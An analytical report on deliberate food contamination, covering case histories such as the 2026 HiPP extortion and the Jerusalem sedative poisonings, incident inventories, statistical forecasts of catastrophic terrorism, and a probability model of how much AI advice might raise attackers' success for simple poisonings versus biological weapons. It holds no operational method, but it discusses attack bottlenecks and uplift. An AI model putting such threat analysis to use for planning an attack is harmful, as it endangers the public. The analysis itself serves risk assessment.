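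In a similar case in 2017, a man emailed German police, threatening to distribute poisoned food to supermarkets unless he received a sum that police believed to be more than €10 million, according to DW's *Suspect questioned in supermarket poison extortion*. The authorities found five contaminated jars of baby food in a shop in southern Germany. They asked customers to check the safety seals on their purchases and report anything suspicious. Security camera footage helped them find a suspect, and a court later sent the man to prison.

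Another baby food case began in March 2026, when somebody emailed the German manufacturer HiPP and demanded €2 million within six days. According to *Austria* (Hubenko, 2026), an article for the broadcaster DW, the company did not notice the message until two weeks after the deadline because the sender had used a group address that staff rarely checked. On 18 April a customer in the Austrian city of Eisenstadt raised the alarm after buying a jar that looked tampered with.

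Associated Press' *Austrian police arrest suspect in supermarket baby food poisoning case* (2026) reports that authorities seized five poisoned jars of baby food in Austria, Slovakia and the Czech Republic before anyone could eat from them. HiPP recalled all its jars from one Austrian supermarket group, and sellers in the other two countries took the whole range off their shelves. Police arrested a 39-year-old man in early May.

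The suspect used to work for HiPP, so the case may belong with those of aggrieved employees as well as those of extortionists. He denies the accusations. According to *Hipp-Erpressungsfall*, a German news report (Knauth, 2026), an Austrian court released him from custody in October while he waits for an indictment, but took his passport and told him where to live. The court still strongly suspects him.

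In the HiPP case, five jars were enough to empty shelves in three countries, although nobody was hurt. A severity scale based on victims would score the case zero, which is correct for injuries but leaves out the cost of the recall and the fear it caused parents, both of which the blackmailer was presumably counting on.

### Five children in Jerusalem

Another baby food case in 2026 has no known motive. In September, Israeli prosecutors indicted a 41-year-old man on charges of putting sedatives into jars of fruit puree in Jerusalem. The Jerusalem Post's *Jerusalem man indicted for poisoning supermarket baby food on Jaffa Street* reports, citing the charge sheet, that five young children needed hospital treatment, two of them under a year old. No child died, and the man has not been convicted.

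The first solid evidence came from the hospital, where children arrived drowsy and unusually weak and blood tests found sedatives. Government laboratories then found the sedatives in the puree too. Police initially had no clear lead, because hundreds of people passed through the shops every day and the suspect had no known link to the families. They went through hundreds of hours of camera footage. Israel's security service helped, but the police gave no motive and did not describe the case as terrorism when they announced that charges were coming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Prosecutors move to indict Beersheba man in sedative-laced baby food case*.

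Two sisters fell ill in early May, and three more children followed in June. The Health Ministry closed the two shops on 17 June, about six weeks after the first poisoning, and later barred them from selling food until they had better quality controls. It did not recall the product nationwide, partly because the importer's own stock was clean and the evidence pointed to a problem confined to the two shops. The response was restrained compared with HiPP's recall across three countries, even though children had been harmed in this case.

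News coverage of the HiPP and Jerusalem cases does not mention AI. This is only weak evidence that AI played no part, because reporters depend on what the police choose to release, and neither case has come to trial.

### Adulteration for profit

The biggest disasters began as ordinary fraud. In 1981 Spanish traders sold industrial oil to the public as cooking oil. The first victims appeared in May, and doctors at first mistook the illness for an infectious pneumonia. A hospital paediatrician helped trace it to the oil the following month, and the government warned the public and offered to swap suspect oil for olive oil.

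About 20,000 people fell ill, many of them with lasting nerve and muscle damage. Death counts range from roughly 300 in the early years to several times that number, depending on how many later deaths are attributed to the oil. Scientists have never established exactly which substance caused the illness. Spanish courts convicted several of the traders in 1989 and later held the state liable for compensation. The disaster also led to Spain's general consumer protection law of 1984.

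China's melamine scandal followed a similar course, with far more victims. Suppliers watered down milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical, to hide the dilution. Parents were complaining to the dairy company Sanlu by the end of 2007, and during 2008 doctors began finding kidney stones in infants, which are rare at that age. Sanlu did not recall its formula until September 2008, after its New Zealand partner had alerted the New Zealand government, which contacted Beijing.

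Chinese officials eventually counted about 300,000 sick children. More than 50,000 of them went to hospital, and six died. Courts sentenced Sanlu's chairwoman to life in prison, and the state executed two men for their part in the trade. China adopted a new food safety law in 2009. Much of the harm came after the first warnings, so the delay is a major part of the scandal, along with the fraud.

In 2023, health officials in North Carolina investigated high blood lead levels in several children and traced the lead to pouches of cinnamon apple sauce. More than 500 children in the United States were affected. The FDA's leading theory is that someone in the supply chain adulterated the cinnamon to make more money. The agency then tested other cinnamon products and warned the public about several.

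### What the frauds can show about scale

| Case | Motive | Toll |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol capsules, 1982 | Unknown | At least 7 killed |
| Oregon restaurants, 1984 | Winning an election | 751 ill, 45 of them in hospital |
| Nickell's capsules, 1986 | Insurance money | 2 killed |
| Michigan ground beef, 2003 | Grievance against a supervisor | 92 ill |
| Japanese frozen food, 2013 | Grievance about pay | More than 2,000 complaints of illness |
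| HiPP baby food, 2026 | Extortion (alleged) | Nobody hurt |
| Jerusalem fruit puree, 2026 | Unknown | 5 children in hospital |
| Spanish cooking oil, 1981 | Profit | About 20,000 ill, at least 300 killed |
| Chinese milk, 2008 | Profit | About 300,000 ill, 6 killed |
| US apple sauce, 2023 | Profit (suspected) | More than 500 children affected |

The melamine fraud made about 400 times as many people ill as the Oregon attack. It shows that contaminated food can reach hundreds of thousands of people before the authorities stop it, even in a country with inspectors and a large modern dairy industry.

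The gap disappears if we count only deaths, since the unidentified Tylenol poisoner killed at least as many people as the melamine scandal did. Of these cases, only the Spanish oil killed more than 50 people. California's size threshold also counts serious injuries, and the melamine case would exceed it by a factor of about a thousand.

Someone who set out to hurt people would not necessarily be able to do more damage than the fraudsters did. The frauds involved many suppliers and dealers who already had customers and kept selling for weeks or months. The harm accumulated through ordinary commerce, and a lone poisoner has no such business to work through.

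People also join a fraud far more readily than a massacre. A dairy supplier who waters down milk can believe that nobody will be badly hurt, and can see competitors doing the same. That belief was false in 2008, but it let many ordinary people take part. There is no reason to think that nearly as many would knowingly poison children. Multiplying melamine's toll by the frequency of deliberate poisonings would therefore combine the size of one kind of event with the probability of another.

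### Why famous cases are a poor sample

These cases illustrate different motives, so their proportions do not show how common each motive is. Extortion is not necessarily three times as common as politics because three cases appear under one and one under the other. The cases are also unusually well documented. A poisoning becomes famous when it kills several strangers, when the victims are children or when the brand is a household name, while a poisoning within a family may get only a paragraph in a local newspaper.

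Failed attempts are harder to find. If a contaminated product makes nobody ill and the culprit sends no demand, people may never complain, test the product or report it. Omitting these attempts makes attackers look more successful than they are. Attacks that hurt people can also go unrecognised, which makes poisoning look rarer than it is. These omissions bias the record in different directions, and it is impossible to tell from the cases alone which error is larger.

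The Oregon case and the Nickell murder show that the second kind of error happens. Officials had an innocent explanation for each and abandoned it only because of a later event, a quarrel inside a commune in Oregon and a second death in the Nickell case. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, so they don't show that many poisonings are hidden in the statistics on food-borne illness.

Some reports describe crimes that never took place. In June 1993 a man in Tacoma, Washington, said that he had found a syringe in a can of Pepsi. A second report came the next day, and similar claims spread around the United States. The first two cans had been made six months apart, which made a common culprit implausible, and the FDA and the FBI ended up investigating the people who had complained. Many of them faced prosecution for false claims. A researcher who counted tampering cases from that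 month's newspaper stories would have included many of these false claims.

Motive is the weakest part of the record, because investigators usually learn it from the person they catch. The Tylenol killer and the Monster with 21 Faces were never caught. If careful, patient people are better at avoiding arrest, the known motives will come from careless and impulsive people, and a threat model based on those motives will have the same bias. A trial helps, but the defendant has good reason to lie about motive.

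Fear of imitation has also delayed publication. Several people died in copycat poisonings after the Tylenol killings. The health officials who investigated the Oregon outbreak, the largest attack of its kind in the United States, did not publish their full study until 1997, partly because they worried about giving others the idea. The medical literature therefore had no full account of the attack for 13 years.

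## What inventories of incidents show

Deliberate attacks on food killed about 17 people a year worldwide between 1946 and 2015, according to the more recent of the two main inventories. Excluding people whom religious cults forced to take poison, the figure is about 10. Both inventories rely heavily on news reports and have large gaps, but they are a better guide to how often people poison food than a handful of famous cases. A statistical forecast from the 2000s predicted that such attacks would become more frequent and much larger, and later records can be used to partially test it.

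### What each inventory counts

Gregory Dalziel, then a researcher at RSIS, searched open sources for malicious contamination anywhere in the food supply chain from 1950 to 2008. He verified 365 incidents, which killed 391 people and injured 4,355. *We shouldn't poison our minds with fear of bioterrorism*, by the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2009), mentions another 126 incidents that Dalziel could not confirm.

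About 72 per cent of the confirmed cases happened in the home. The culprit was typically a friend, relative, neighbour or co-worker who wanted to hurt a particular person. Most of the inventory therefore consists of ordinary murders and attempted murders, which makes it a poor guide to attacks on strangers. RSIS attributed only four of the incidents to terrorist groups, and the last of these was a failed attempt in 1992.

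Schneier counts 19 cases that killed ten or more people. They make up about 5 per cent of all cases but caused at least 190 of the 391 deaths. Four of the 19 involved serial killers who were active for several years, so those deaths did not come from single attacks.

Dalziel (2011), in *Assessing the terrorist threat to the food supply*, later looked at a separate database of 87,000 terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2008. Only 127 targeted food or water, and 115 of those were physical assaults, for example on delivery trucks in war zones. At most 12, or about one in 7,000 incidents in the database, could have been poisonings.

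In *Contextual Factors Among Indiscriminate or Large Attacks on Food or Water Supplies*, public health researchers Brainard and Hunter found 224 attacks on food and 84 on water between 1946 and July 2015. They counted an attack only if it was indiscriminate or had more than four victims, which excludes most household murders. They included a threat if there was evidence that somebody meant it, such as specific details or a criminal investigation, and they counted a series of linked poisonings as one incident. Dalziel's inventory was one of their sources, so the two lists overlap and neither can be used as independent confirmation of the other.

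In 140 of the 224 food incidents counted as attacks (62 per cent), somebody swallowed the contaminant. Another 60 were only threats, mostly from extortionists, and in 14 cases somebody discovered the plot before anyone ate the food. The 62 per cent is not a success rate for would-be poisoners, because the total includes threats that nobody tried to carry out and omits failed attempts that never reached the news.

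Extortion was the most common known motive, behind 49 of the food attacks, but it led to only one death. The 36 political attacks killed 316 people. Personal malice accounted for 20 attacks and 48 deaths, and labour disputes for 11 attacks. Business rivals killed 49 people. A single attack in China in 2002 killed 38 of them, more than five times the known toll of the Tylenol killings. The motive was unclear in 57 attacks, a quarter of the total.

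These figures support the usual police advice to be careful but not alarmed when a blackmailer threatens a supermarket. Nobody had issued a warning in 94 per cent of the food attacks that reached a victim. A public threat is therefore weak evidence that people are about to be hurt, and the absence of a threat doesn't mean they are safe.

### Deaths per year

Brainard and Hunter count 1,171 deaths from the food attacks over about 69.5 years, an average of about 17 a year.

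At least 509 of those deaths, or 43 per cent, happened when religious cults staged mass suicides and killed members who had not chosen to die. The best known is Jonestown, Guyana, where more than 900 people died in 1978. Brainard and Hunter excluded adults who killed themselves but counted groups of poisoned children as murder victims. These deaths belong in a count of deliberate poisonings, but a threat model for attacks on the public should leave them out because the killers already controlled their victims and did not need to contaminate anything secretly. Excluding them leaves 662 deaths, or about 10 a year.

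The average also depends on when the count begins. Brainard and Hunter date 790 of the deaths to after 1948, so the other 381, almost a third, must have occurred in the first three years of the 70-year record.

| What is counted | Deaths | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Brainard and Hunter, all food attacks, 1946 to mid-2015 | 1,171 | 17 |
| The same, without the cult deaths | 662 | 10 |
| Brainard and Hunter, food attacks after 1948 | 790 | 12 |
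| The same, without the cult deaths | 281 | 4 |
| Dalziel, 1950 to 2008 | 391 | 7 |

The last figure from Brainard and Hunter assumes that all the cult deaths came after 1948, as those at Jonestown did. Their total is three times Dalziel's, even though they exclude small household poisonings, because it includes the cult deaths and those from the deadly early years. Dalziel's inventory starts after those years, and his total of 391 is less than the number of cult deaths, so he can't have counted all of them. Without those two groups, Brainard and Hunter's total is lower than Dalziel's, as one would expect given that they exclude household poisonings.

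Including attacks on water would add about three deaths a year. Nearly all of those deaths come from one alleged campaign, in which the Rhodesian government is believed to have killed more than 200 people between 1978 and 1980.

Injuries are harder to average. Dalziel's total works out at about 74 a year, but the Oregon salad bars alone account for a sixth of all the injuries counted. Brainard and Hunter focus on deaths because deaths are easier to confirm, and they accept that this neglects disabling illness.

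By any of these counts, attacks cause a tiny part of the harm from contaminated food. Dalziel cites an estimate of 5,000 deaths a year from food-borne illness in the United States alone. That is more than four times the number of deaths Brainard and Hunter found from attacks worldwide over seven decades.

### Missing cases and doubtful ones

The true number of attacks is probably much higher than either inventory records, because both depend on what newspapers report and what researchers can find in English. Dalziel took 60 per cent of his cases from the United States, Britain and Australia, and his first Chinese case dates from 1992. Brainard and Hunter found 44 attacks in China, but they too searched only with English phrases.

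A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The United States, Canada and Britain have about 6 per cent of the world's people but 76 of the 224 food attacks that Brainard and Hunter counted. If people everywhere attacked food at the same rate as in these three countries, the true number of attacks would be nearly six times the recorded one. Multiplying the deaths by six gives about 100 a year, or somewhat under 60 without the cult deaths. These death figures are probably too high, because a poisoning elsewhere is more likely to reach the English-language press if it kills many people.

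The inventories could also be missing attacks for other reasons, including large ones. Governments can suppress evidence of their own crimes. Brainard and Hunter mention, for example, poisonings of indigenous communities by the Brazilian government between 1957 and 1965, but nobody recorded the number of victims. Officials can also mistake an attack for an accident, as they did for a year in Oregon. Still, the inventories would have to omit more than 99 per cent of deaths for the worldwide toll from attacks to match the American toll from ordinary food-borne illness.

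Some of the recorded attacks may not have been attacks. Brainard and Hunter included 103 incidents on the basis of only one original report. When an incident had several reports, some commonly alleged a crime while others suggested negligence. Only 104 of the 308 food and water incidents, about a third, had a documented confession, indictment or conviction. Brainard and Hunter suspect that many convictions go unreported, so the other two-thirds were not necessarily accidents.

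Brainard and Hunter deal with this better than earlier researchers did. They scored each incident on six questions, such as whether two independent reports agreed and whether an official body had said the act was deliberate. By their scores, 129 of the food attacks were credible or highly credible, and 95 had weak or poor support. Only 28 of the 84 water attacks were in the upper two groups. The paper does not break down the deaths by credibility, so readers can't tell from its tables how far the annual rate would fall without the poorly supported cases.

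The paper also contains arithmetic errors. It assigns 1,024 deaths to one group of food attacks and calls this 94 per cent of the total, which would make the total about 1,090. The correct total is probably 1,171, the exact sum of the deaths listed under each motive, which would make the share 87 per cent. The paper also describes 30 of the 308 incidents as 3 per cent, when they are nearly 10 per cent. These errors don't change the rough size of the annual toll, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

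### A forecast of larger attacks

Officials and researchers in the 2000s expected much worse than these averages. Dalziel quotes an FDA document, declassified in 2003, that found a "high likelihood" that food terrorism would affect a significant number of people within a year. His inventory contains no confirmed attack by a terrorist group in the next five years.

The economists Mohtadi and Murshid (2009) made a more careful forecast in *Risk Analysis of Chemical, Biological, or Radionuclear Threats*. They estimated a 10 to 30 per cent probability of an attack causing at least 5,000 deaths and injuries combined, and found that the expected interval between such attacks was shrinking every year. These figures include attacks on targets other than food.

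An average of past events is little use for predicting something larger than anything in the record. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to plan for floods, tries to solve this by studying only the largest events. In a companion paper, Mohtadi and Murshid (2009), in *The risk of catastrophic terrorism*, explain how they applied it to terrorism. They divided the record into half-years, took the worst day in each, and fitted a curve to those maximums:

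G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

G(x) is the probability that the worst day in a half-year has no more than x casualties. The location μ sets the general level of these maximums, and the scale σ sets how widely they vary. The shape ξ matters most for catastrophes. If ξ is negative, there is a limit to how bad an event can be, but if it is positive, the curve has a "heavy tail", meaning that the probability of larger events falls slowly. For example, when ξ equals 1 and x is large, a maximum above 2x is about half as likely as one above x.

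Mohtadi and Murshid also let the curve change over time because terrorists, unlike earthquakes, adapt. If the worst events in the data get larger from decade to decade, the model projects that growth forward, so it can forecast many large attacks from a record that contains few.

The heavy tail also affects the comparison between CBRN and conventional weapons. The companion paper puts the annual risk of a day with 1,000 casualties at 28 per cent for CBRN attacks (excluding nuclear weapons) and 56 per cent for conventional ones. For 10,000 casualties, CBRN attacks carry the higher risk, at 8 per cent compared with 3 per cent. These figures only weakly support AI developers' focus on CBRN. Mohtadi and Murshid call their own analysis "at best crude", and the figures consist largely of injuries because CBRN attacks had killed too few people for the model to estimate deaths.

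The forecast is even weaker for food. Only about 60 of the roughly 450 CBRN incidents in the data involved food. In *Optimal Security Investments and Catastrophic Terrorism*, Mohtadi and Agiwal (2007) multiplied the general risk by that share, about 13 per cent, to estimate the risk to food companies. This assumes that an attack on food is as likely to be enormous as any other CBRN attack. The historical record gives little support for that assumption. The largest food attack with a well-documented toll, in Oregon, made 751 people ill, while the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway injured thousands.

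### How the forecast has fared

In *Analyzing Catastrophic Terrorist Events with Applications to the Food Industry*, Mohtadi and Murshid (2007) predicted a CBRN attack on the scale of the Tokyo attack by 2009, and an attack by any means that killed 1,000 people within ten years. No terrorist group carried out a chemical or biological attack of that size by the end of 2009. The second prediction came true in 2014, when Islamic State killed more than 1,000 captured recruits at Camp Speicher in Iraq. The method did better with conventional violence, for which there were data on some 26,000 incidents.

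The best available check for food is the list in Lieb's (2022) *Updates to Dalziel's Food Defence (Defense) Events*, which covers 2008 to 2022 and has 25 entries, with about 270 deaths in total. Treating it as a direct continuation of Dalziel's inventory would suggest that annual deaths had nearly tripled, to 18.

Lieb's list of 25 entries mixes attacks with accidents and fraud, including the melamine scandal and a norovirus outbreak. Going by Lieb's descriptions, only about a dozen entries are clearly deliberate tampering, and they killed at least seven people, or roughly one every two years. Even that small number is uncertain, because four of the seven deaths come from a report that Ukrainian civilians poisoned Russian soldiers in 2022. Lieb lists four deaths and more than 500 injuries for that event, but an article by Lieb and Bashura gives two deaths and 28 soldiers in hospital.

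A dozen attacks in 15 years is also far below Dalziel's rate of six a year, but the difference may largely reflect a thinner search and doesn't show that attacks have become rarer. Lieb compiled the list during an internship, from open sources and suggestions by members of two food defence groups, and it contains very few of the household poisonings that dominate Dalziel's inventory. Dalziel's own data are better evidence of change over time. According to Lieb and Bashura, he found that annual cases rose in the mid-1980s, when extortion became more common, and fell between 2004 and 2008.

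The size of attacks is as hard to judge as their frequency. Only one attack after 2008 has more than 1,000 reported victims, the contamination of Japanese frozen food, for which Lieb counts 2,800 complaints as injuries. Brainard and Hunter list what may be the same event, with 2,843 people reported ill in Japan, but they attribute it to food imported from China. If so, at least one inventory has the details wrong.

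Neither Brainard and Hunter nor Lieb records a deliberate attack on food with 5,000 casualties, but this is only weak evidence against Mohtadi and Agiwal's forecast. Their table puts the general risk of a CBRN event of that size at 17 per cent in 2007, 52 per cent in 2017 and 77 per cent in 2027. They don't say so, but these appear to be risks for a single year, because the figures rise too slowly to be running totals. Scaled down to food, the figures imply a chance of a little over 40 per cent that no such attack would happen between 2007 and 2022.

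A more basic problem with the claim of a rising trend, as Brainard and Hunter point out, is that Mohtadi and Murshid did not adjust for population growth, though the world's population more than doubled over the period of the CBRN data. Brainard and Hunter declined to look for trends in their own inventory because changes in news coverage, government secrecy and detection methods can all look like changes in the number of attacks. The starting date also matters, because Mohtadi and Murshid's CBRN data begin in 1950, just after the three years in which Brainard and Hunter place almost a third of all deaths from food attacks.

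The same weaknesses would make it hard to detect an effect of AI in these records. Brainard and Hunter's inventory lists an average of two food attacks a year in which somebody swallowed the contaminant. If AI doubled that to four, researchers would need several years of consistent counts to distinguish the increase from chance, and nobody has counted consistently since 2015.

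## What limited past attackers

Simple mass attacks are rare mainly because very few people attempt them. Most researchers who have written on the question agree about that, but they disagree about what else holds attackers back. Their explanations include attackers' preference for other weapons, lack of access, incompetence, and the work of police and health officials. The answer affects how much AI could help attackers, because advice can't overcome all of these limits.

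### Few people want to kill strangers

The United States has about 13,000 homicides a year, but in many recent years it has had fewer than 25 terrorist attacks, according to START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. Killing a particular person therefore seems far more common than killing strangers for a cause. The poisonings in Dalziel's inventory follow the same pattern, since most happened at home.

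Even people who approve of mass violence rarely commit it. In RAND's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?* (2017), Brian Michael Jenkins used opinion polls to estimate that roughly 60,000 men in the United States might hold extremist jihadist views. In the nearly 16 years after September 2001, only 25 home-grown jihadists carried out attacks, or about one in 2,400. (Jenkins calls this a few ten-thousandths of 1 per cent, which is too low by a factor of a hundred.) The attacks killed about five people each on average. If 1 per cent of the 60,000 had carried out equally deadly attacks, they would have killed about 3,000 people, roughly as many as died on 11 September.

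Arrests explain only a small part of the gap. The authorities thwarted more than three-quarters of American plots in this period, and 20 attacks went ahead, so there were at least 80 plots, most of them involving one person. So even if the authorities had stopped nobody, only about one sympathiser in several hundred would have attacked. This is a rough estimate, because polls measure sympathy badly and fear of arrest must deter some people from plotting at all. Still, unwillingness seems to have prevented far more attacks than the authorities did.

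The RAND commentary gives several reasons for the low turnout. Supporting violence is different from being willing to commit it, and many sympathisers are satisfied with making threats online. It is also hard to remotely persuade an unreceptive person to commit murder or to die.

Mother Jones' *Suicide Is the Gating Item That Prevents Most Cases of Small-Scale Terror* (2016) offers a narrower explanation, that few people are willing to carry out an attack that will end in their death or life in prison. According to the article, the means of mass killing are trivially easy to buy in the United States, so weapons aren't the limit. This explanation fits shootings and car bombs better than poisonings, because a poisoner doesn't usually expect to die. But poisoning strangers is rare too, which suggests that most people's reluctance to hurt strangers matters more than their fear of death.

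### Groups prefer other weapons

Terrorist groups have members willing to kill strangers, yet they almost never poison food. Dalziel argues that they prefer simple operations with weapons they already know and trust. After failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007, Newsweek cited the doctors among the suspects as a reminder that terrorists could have biomedical skills. Dalziel replied that these doctors had chosen car bombs. He also cites the US Department of Homeland Security, which had no credible information that al-Qaeda was planning to attack food and thought the group wanted "visually dramatic destruction".

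Schneier (2010) also argued, in *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?*, that terrorists want to frighten the public and impress their own supporters, and that after 11 September only something spectacular would do both. This part of his explanation has not held up well, because by 2017, according to RAND, both al-Qaeda and Islamic State were urging followers to carry out attacks they could easily manage.

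A group's preferences can therefore change within a few years. But the change Schneier missed was towards vehicles, knives and guns, not food, which gives some support to Dalziel's view that groups choose what is familiar. Neither explanation covers people who act alone out of a grievance, like the workers in Michigan and Japan.

### Access, competence and detection

Brainard and Hunter emphasize opportunity most, particularly access to dangerous substances. They found that availability usually determined what a poisoner used. They also cite Li and colleagues, who argued that restricting public access to one class of poison had reduced attacks with it in China. A fall in attacks with one poison doesn't prove that poisonings fell overall, because some people may have switched to another method, though it would be surprising if everyone had.

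Access to the food also matters. Attacks aimed at manufacturers and retailers were among the least successful in the inventory, and Brainard and Hunter think the industry's security standards probably explain this. They concede that companies may also have kept some incidents quiet.

Schneier argues that the attack itself is the easiest part of terrorism. Plotters have to bring together people, materials and a plan without making a mistake or attracting an informer, and many of those arrested in the United States were amateurs who could not have carried out their plans. But he also thinks terrorism is easy for a loner who is willing to die. If he is right about both, incompetence limits ambitious plots much more than it limits the simplest attacks.

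Much of Dalziel's evidence of incompetence concerns biological and chemical weapons. He quotes a biological weapons scholar who found extremist manuals on the subject "crude to the point of being useless". He adds that written instructions do not give a reader tacit knowledge, the practical skill acquired through repetition. This is good evidence that a lack of expertise limits people's ability to make such weapons, but weak evidence about people who use an existing poison.

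Experience may have more effect on how often groups attack than on how many people they kill. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of methods for assessing terrorism risk, describes a study of nearly 400 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2008. Larger and more experienced groups attacked more often, but their attacks were no deadlier. This counts against the view that better-organised attackers would make simple attacks much larger. However, the study measured only the attacks that groups managed to carry out, so it can't show how many attacks incompetence prevented.

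The police limit the size of plots as well as their number. According to RAND, would-be attackers keep their conspiracies tiny because they worry that a recruit might be an informant.

Public health systems can limit how many people contaminated food hurts, even though they can't stop someone from contaminating it. Schneier points out that the systems built for accidental contamination also work against deliberate attacks. They can work even when nobody suspects a crime, as in Oregon.

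The idea that health systems keep attacks small is plausible but largely untested. Brainard and Hunter are confident that identifying a poison quickly is valuable, and they cite a case in which it was credited with saving lives. But they found scientific papers on only 21 of their 308 food and water incidents, and none of those papers systematically analysed the public health response.

### Vulnerability and threat

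In 2004 Tommy Thompson, the departing US health secretary, said he could not understand why terrorists had not attacked the food supply, "because it is so easy to do". Dalziel thinks food defence analysts usually reason this way, and that the reasoning is bad. They find a weakness, imagine somebody exploiting it, and so assume four things that the weakness does not establish: that an attacker is capable, that the attacker wants to exploit this particular weakness, that the attack works, and that every defence fails.

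Dalziel wants analysts to assess the threat instead, by asking who intends to attack and whether they could. He defines intention as a planned future action, not general hostility or boasting in propaganda. Capability includes people, planning and leadership as well as materials. An attacker's "net" capability is their "gross" capability after accounting for defences, so better food inspection can reduce a threat even if the attacker is as skilled as before.

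His historical example is Britain before the Second World War. The British were so preoccupied with their vulnerability to German bombers that they overlooked the aircraft's limited range. Germany could not carry out the bombing they feared without bases in France and Belgium. But it conquered both countries in 1940 and then bombed British cities for months. The British misjudged the threat in 1938, but even a correct assessment would have been dangerously out of date two years later. Anyone who predicts AI misuse from past attackers' limits faces the same difficulty.

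Another problem is that defenders can inspect their own weaknesses much more easily than they can discover a stranger's plans. Dalziel also focuses mainly on terrorist organisations, and most of the poisoners in the case reports did not belong to one. He is right that an easy target is not necessarily a threatened one, but the lack of known terrorist plots against food is weak evidence about the threat from angry employees.

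Jackson and Frelinger (2009), in *Emerging Threats and Security Planning*, suggest a compromise in which planners first ask whether a new threat is a "niche threat" that existing security work can handle. If it isn't, they rank it by how easily attackers could carry it out. Dalziel puts food attacks in the niche category. That seems reasonable for small poisonings, since police, food companies and health officials already deal with them.

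Tests of AI models can make the mistake Dalziel describes, treating a dangerous capability as if it were a risk. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) uses the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. AI models write such messages well, but phishing reports to the FBI's complaint centre did not rise notably in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Phishing recorded by an industry group dropped suddenly when a free service for registering web addresses closed.

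Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing the messages was probably not the bottleneck. They allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt AI, so two years of figures aren't enough to be sure. The example still shows why an impressive ability may change little if attackers lacked something else.

### A model of success

Analysts often calculate terrorism risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability multiplied by consequence. National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found these three parts a suitable way to break risk down. To see what AI might add, it helps to divide the chance of a successful attack differently:

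P = W × A × K × E

P, the probability that a given person carries out a successful attack, is the product of four factors. W is the probability that the person seriously sets out to do it, A is the probability of having access to what the attack requires, K is the probability of knowing enough, and E is the probability of escaping notice for long enough. A low value for any one factor keeps P low. Each factor is conditional on the earlier ones, so K is the share of willing people with access who also know enough.

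Suppose an AI model gives everyone perfect advice, which raises K to 1 and changes nothing else. The probability of success is then multiplied by 1/K, where K is the original value. Success becomes about 11 per cent more likely if K was 0.9, and a hundred times as likely if K was 0.01. This is the main argument that AI adds less to simple harms than to biological weapons.

K is probably low for biological weapons. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, notes that only a small percentage of people have the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and that even fewer have both the expertise and the desire to use it. He also notes that society might keep the risk low by restricting key materials and technologies, which would mean a low value for A in the model. If the chance of an attack is tiny, it may still be tiny after being multiplied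 by a hundred.

A large proportional increase can also mean fewer additional attacks than a small one. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Simple attack | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| People who set out to do it each year | 100 | 10 |
| Access | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Knowledge | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Escaping notice | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Successful attacks a year | 9 | 0.002 |
| The same, with perfect advice | 10 | 0.2 |

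Perfect advice multiplies the rate of simple attacks by 1.11, which adds one attack a year. It multiplies the rate of biological attacks by 100, from one every 500 years to one every five. Most people would find the second change more alarming, but only because they expect a biological attack to hurt far more people. The larger multiplier doesn't by itself show that the second change does more harm.

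The number of steps in an attack affects who is likely to carry it out. *Who Should We Fear More* models a biological release as a chain of independent steps, in which skilled and well-resourced actors do better at each step but are much rarer. In an invented example, ten strong actors each pass a step with probability 0.9, and 10,000 weak actors each pass with probability 0.3. If the attack takes ten steps, the expected number of successes is about 3.5 for the strong group and 0.06 for the weak group. If it takes two steps, the numbers are about 8 and 900.

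*Who Should We Fear More* finds that when the steps of an attack differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit, so help with an easy step achieves little. AI could therefore change who is likely to carry out a biological attack if it removed enough of the difficult steps. The finding also fits the case reports on simple poisonings, many of which were carried out by individuals with few resources.

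### Where the argument is weakest

The 11 per cent figure depends on what counts as knowledge. K may well be 0.9 if it means only knowing that a method exists and roughly how it works. But Brobst blames many failed attacks on poor logistics and technical incompetence, and a person can understand a method without being able to plan an attack. If only 30 per cent of those who understand the method can also plan the attack, K is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, and perfect advice would make success almost four times as likely. That is still far less than a hundredfold, but it is no longer negligible. We can't estimate K from the historical record because the inventories leave out most failed attempts.

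Real advice isn't perfect, and people differ in how well they can use it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of AI's effects on biological risk, calls a lack of tacit knowledge and experimental skill a significant barrier for non-experts, though it also reports an argument that people overstate this barrier. It suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, the hundredfold increase is an upper limit that most users would not approach.

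The model also goes wrong if it treats related factors as independent. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, makes this criticism of the standard formula for terrorism risk. For biological weapons, the relationship between ability and motive probably makes AI more dangerous than the simple calculation implies. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that a person able to release a plague is likely to have a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, and so is unlikely to want to release one.

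Suppose that 100 people in a population of a million would use a biological weapon if they could, and that 1 per cent of the population has the expertise. If willingness and expertise were unrelated, one person would have both. If experts were a hundred times less likely than other people to be willing, the expected number would be about 0.01, or one person in a population of 100 million. Perfect advice would give the expertise to about 100 willing people in either case, multiplying the number of capable attackers by 100 in the first case and by 10,000 in the second. The increase is much smaller for simple attacks, because even if only half of willing attackers already know enough, perfect advice can at most double the number who are capable.

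Amodei thinks the best objection to his own view is that most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a process that takes months, even with an AI model guiding them. He calls this "very flimsy protection", since terrorists have sometimes prepared for a long time and a single patient attacker could be enough. Still, the objection suggests that W is lower for biological weapons than the number of violent people would imply. AI could raise W by helping people who would otherwise give up when something went wrong. Persistence matters less for simple attacks because they take less time.

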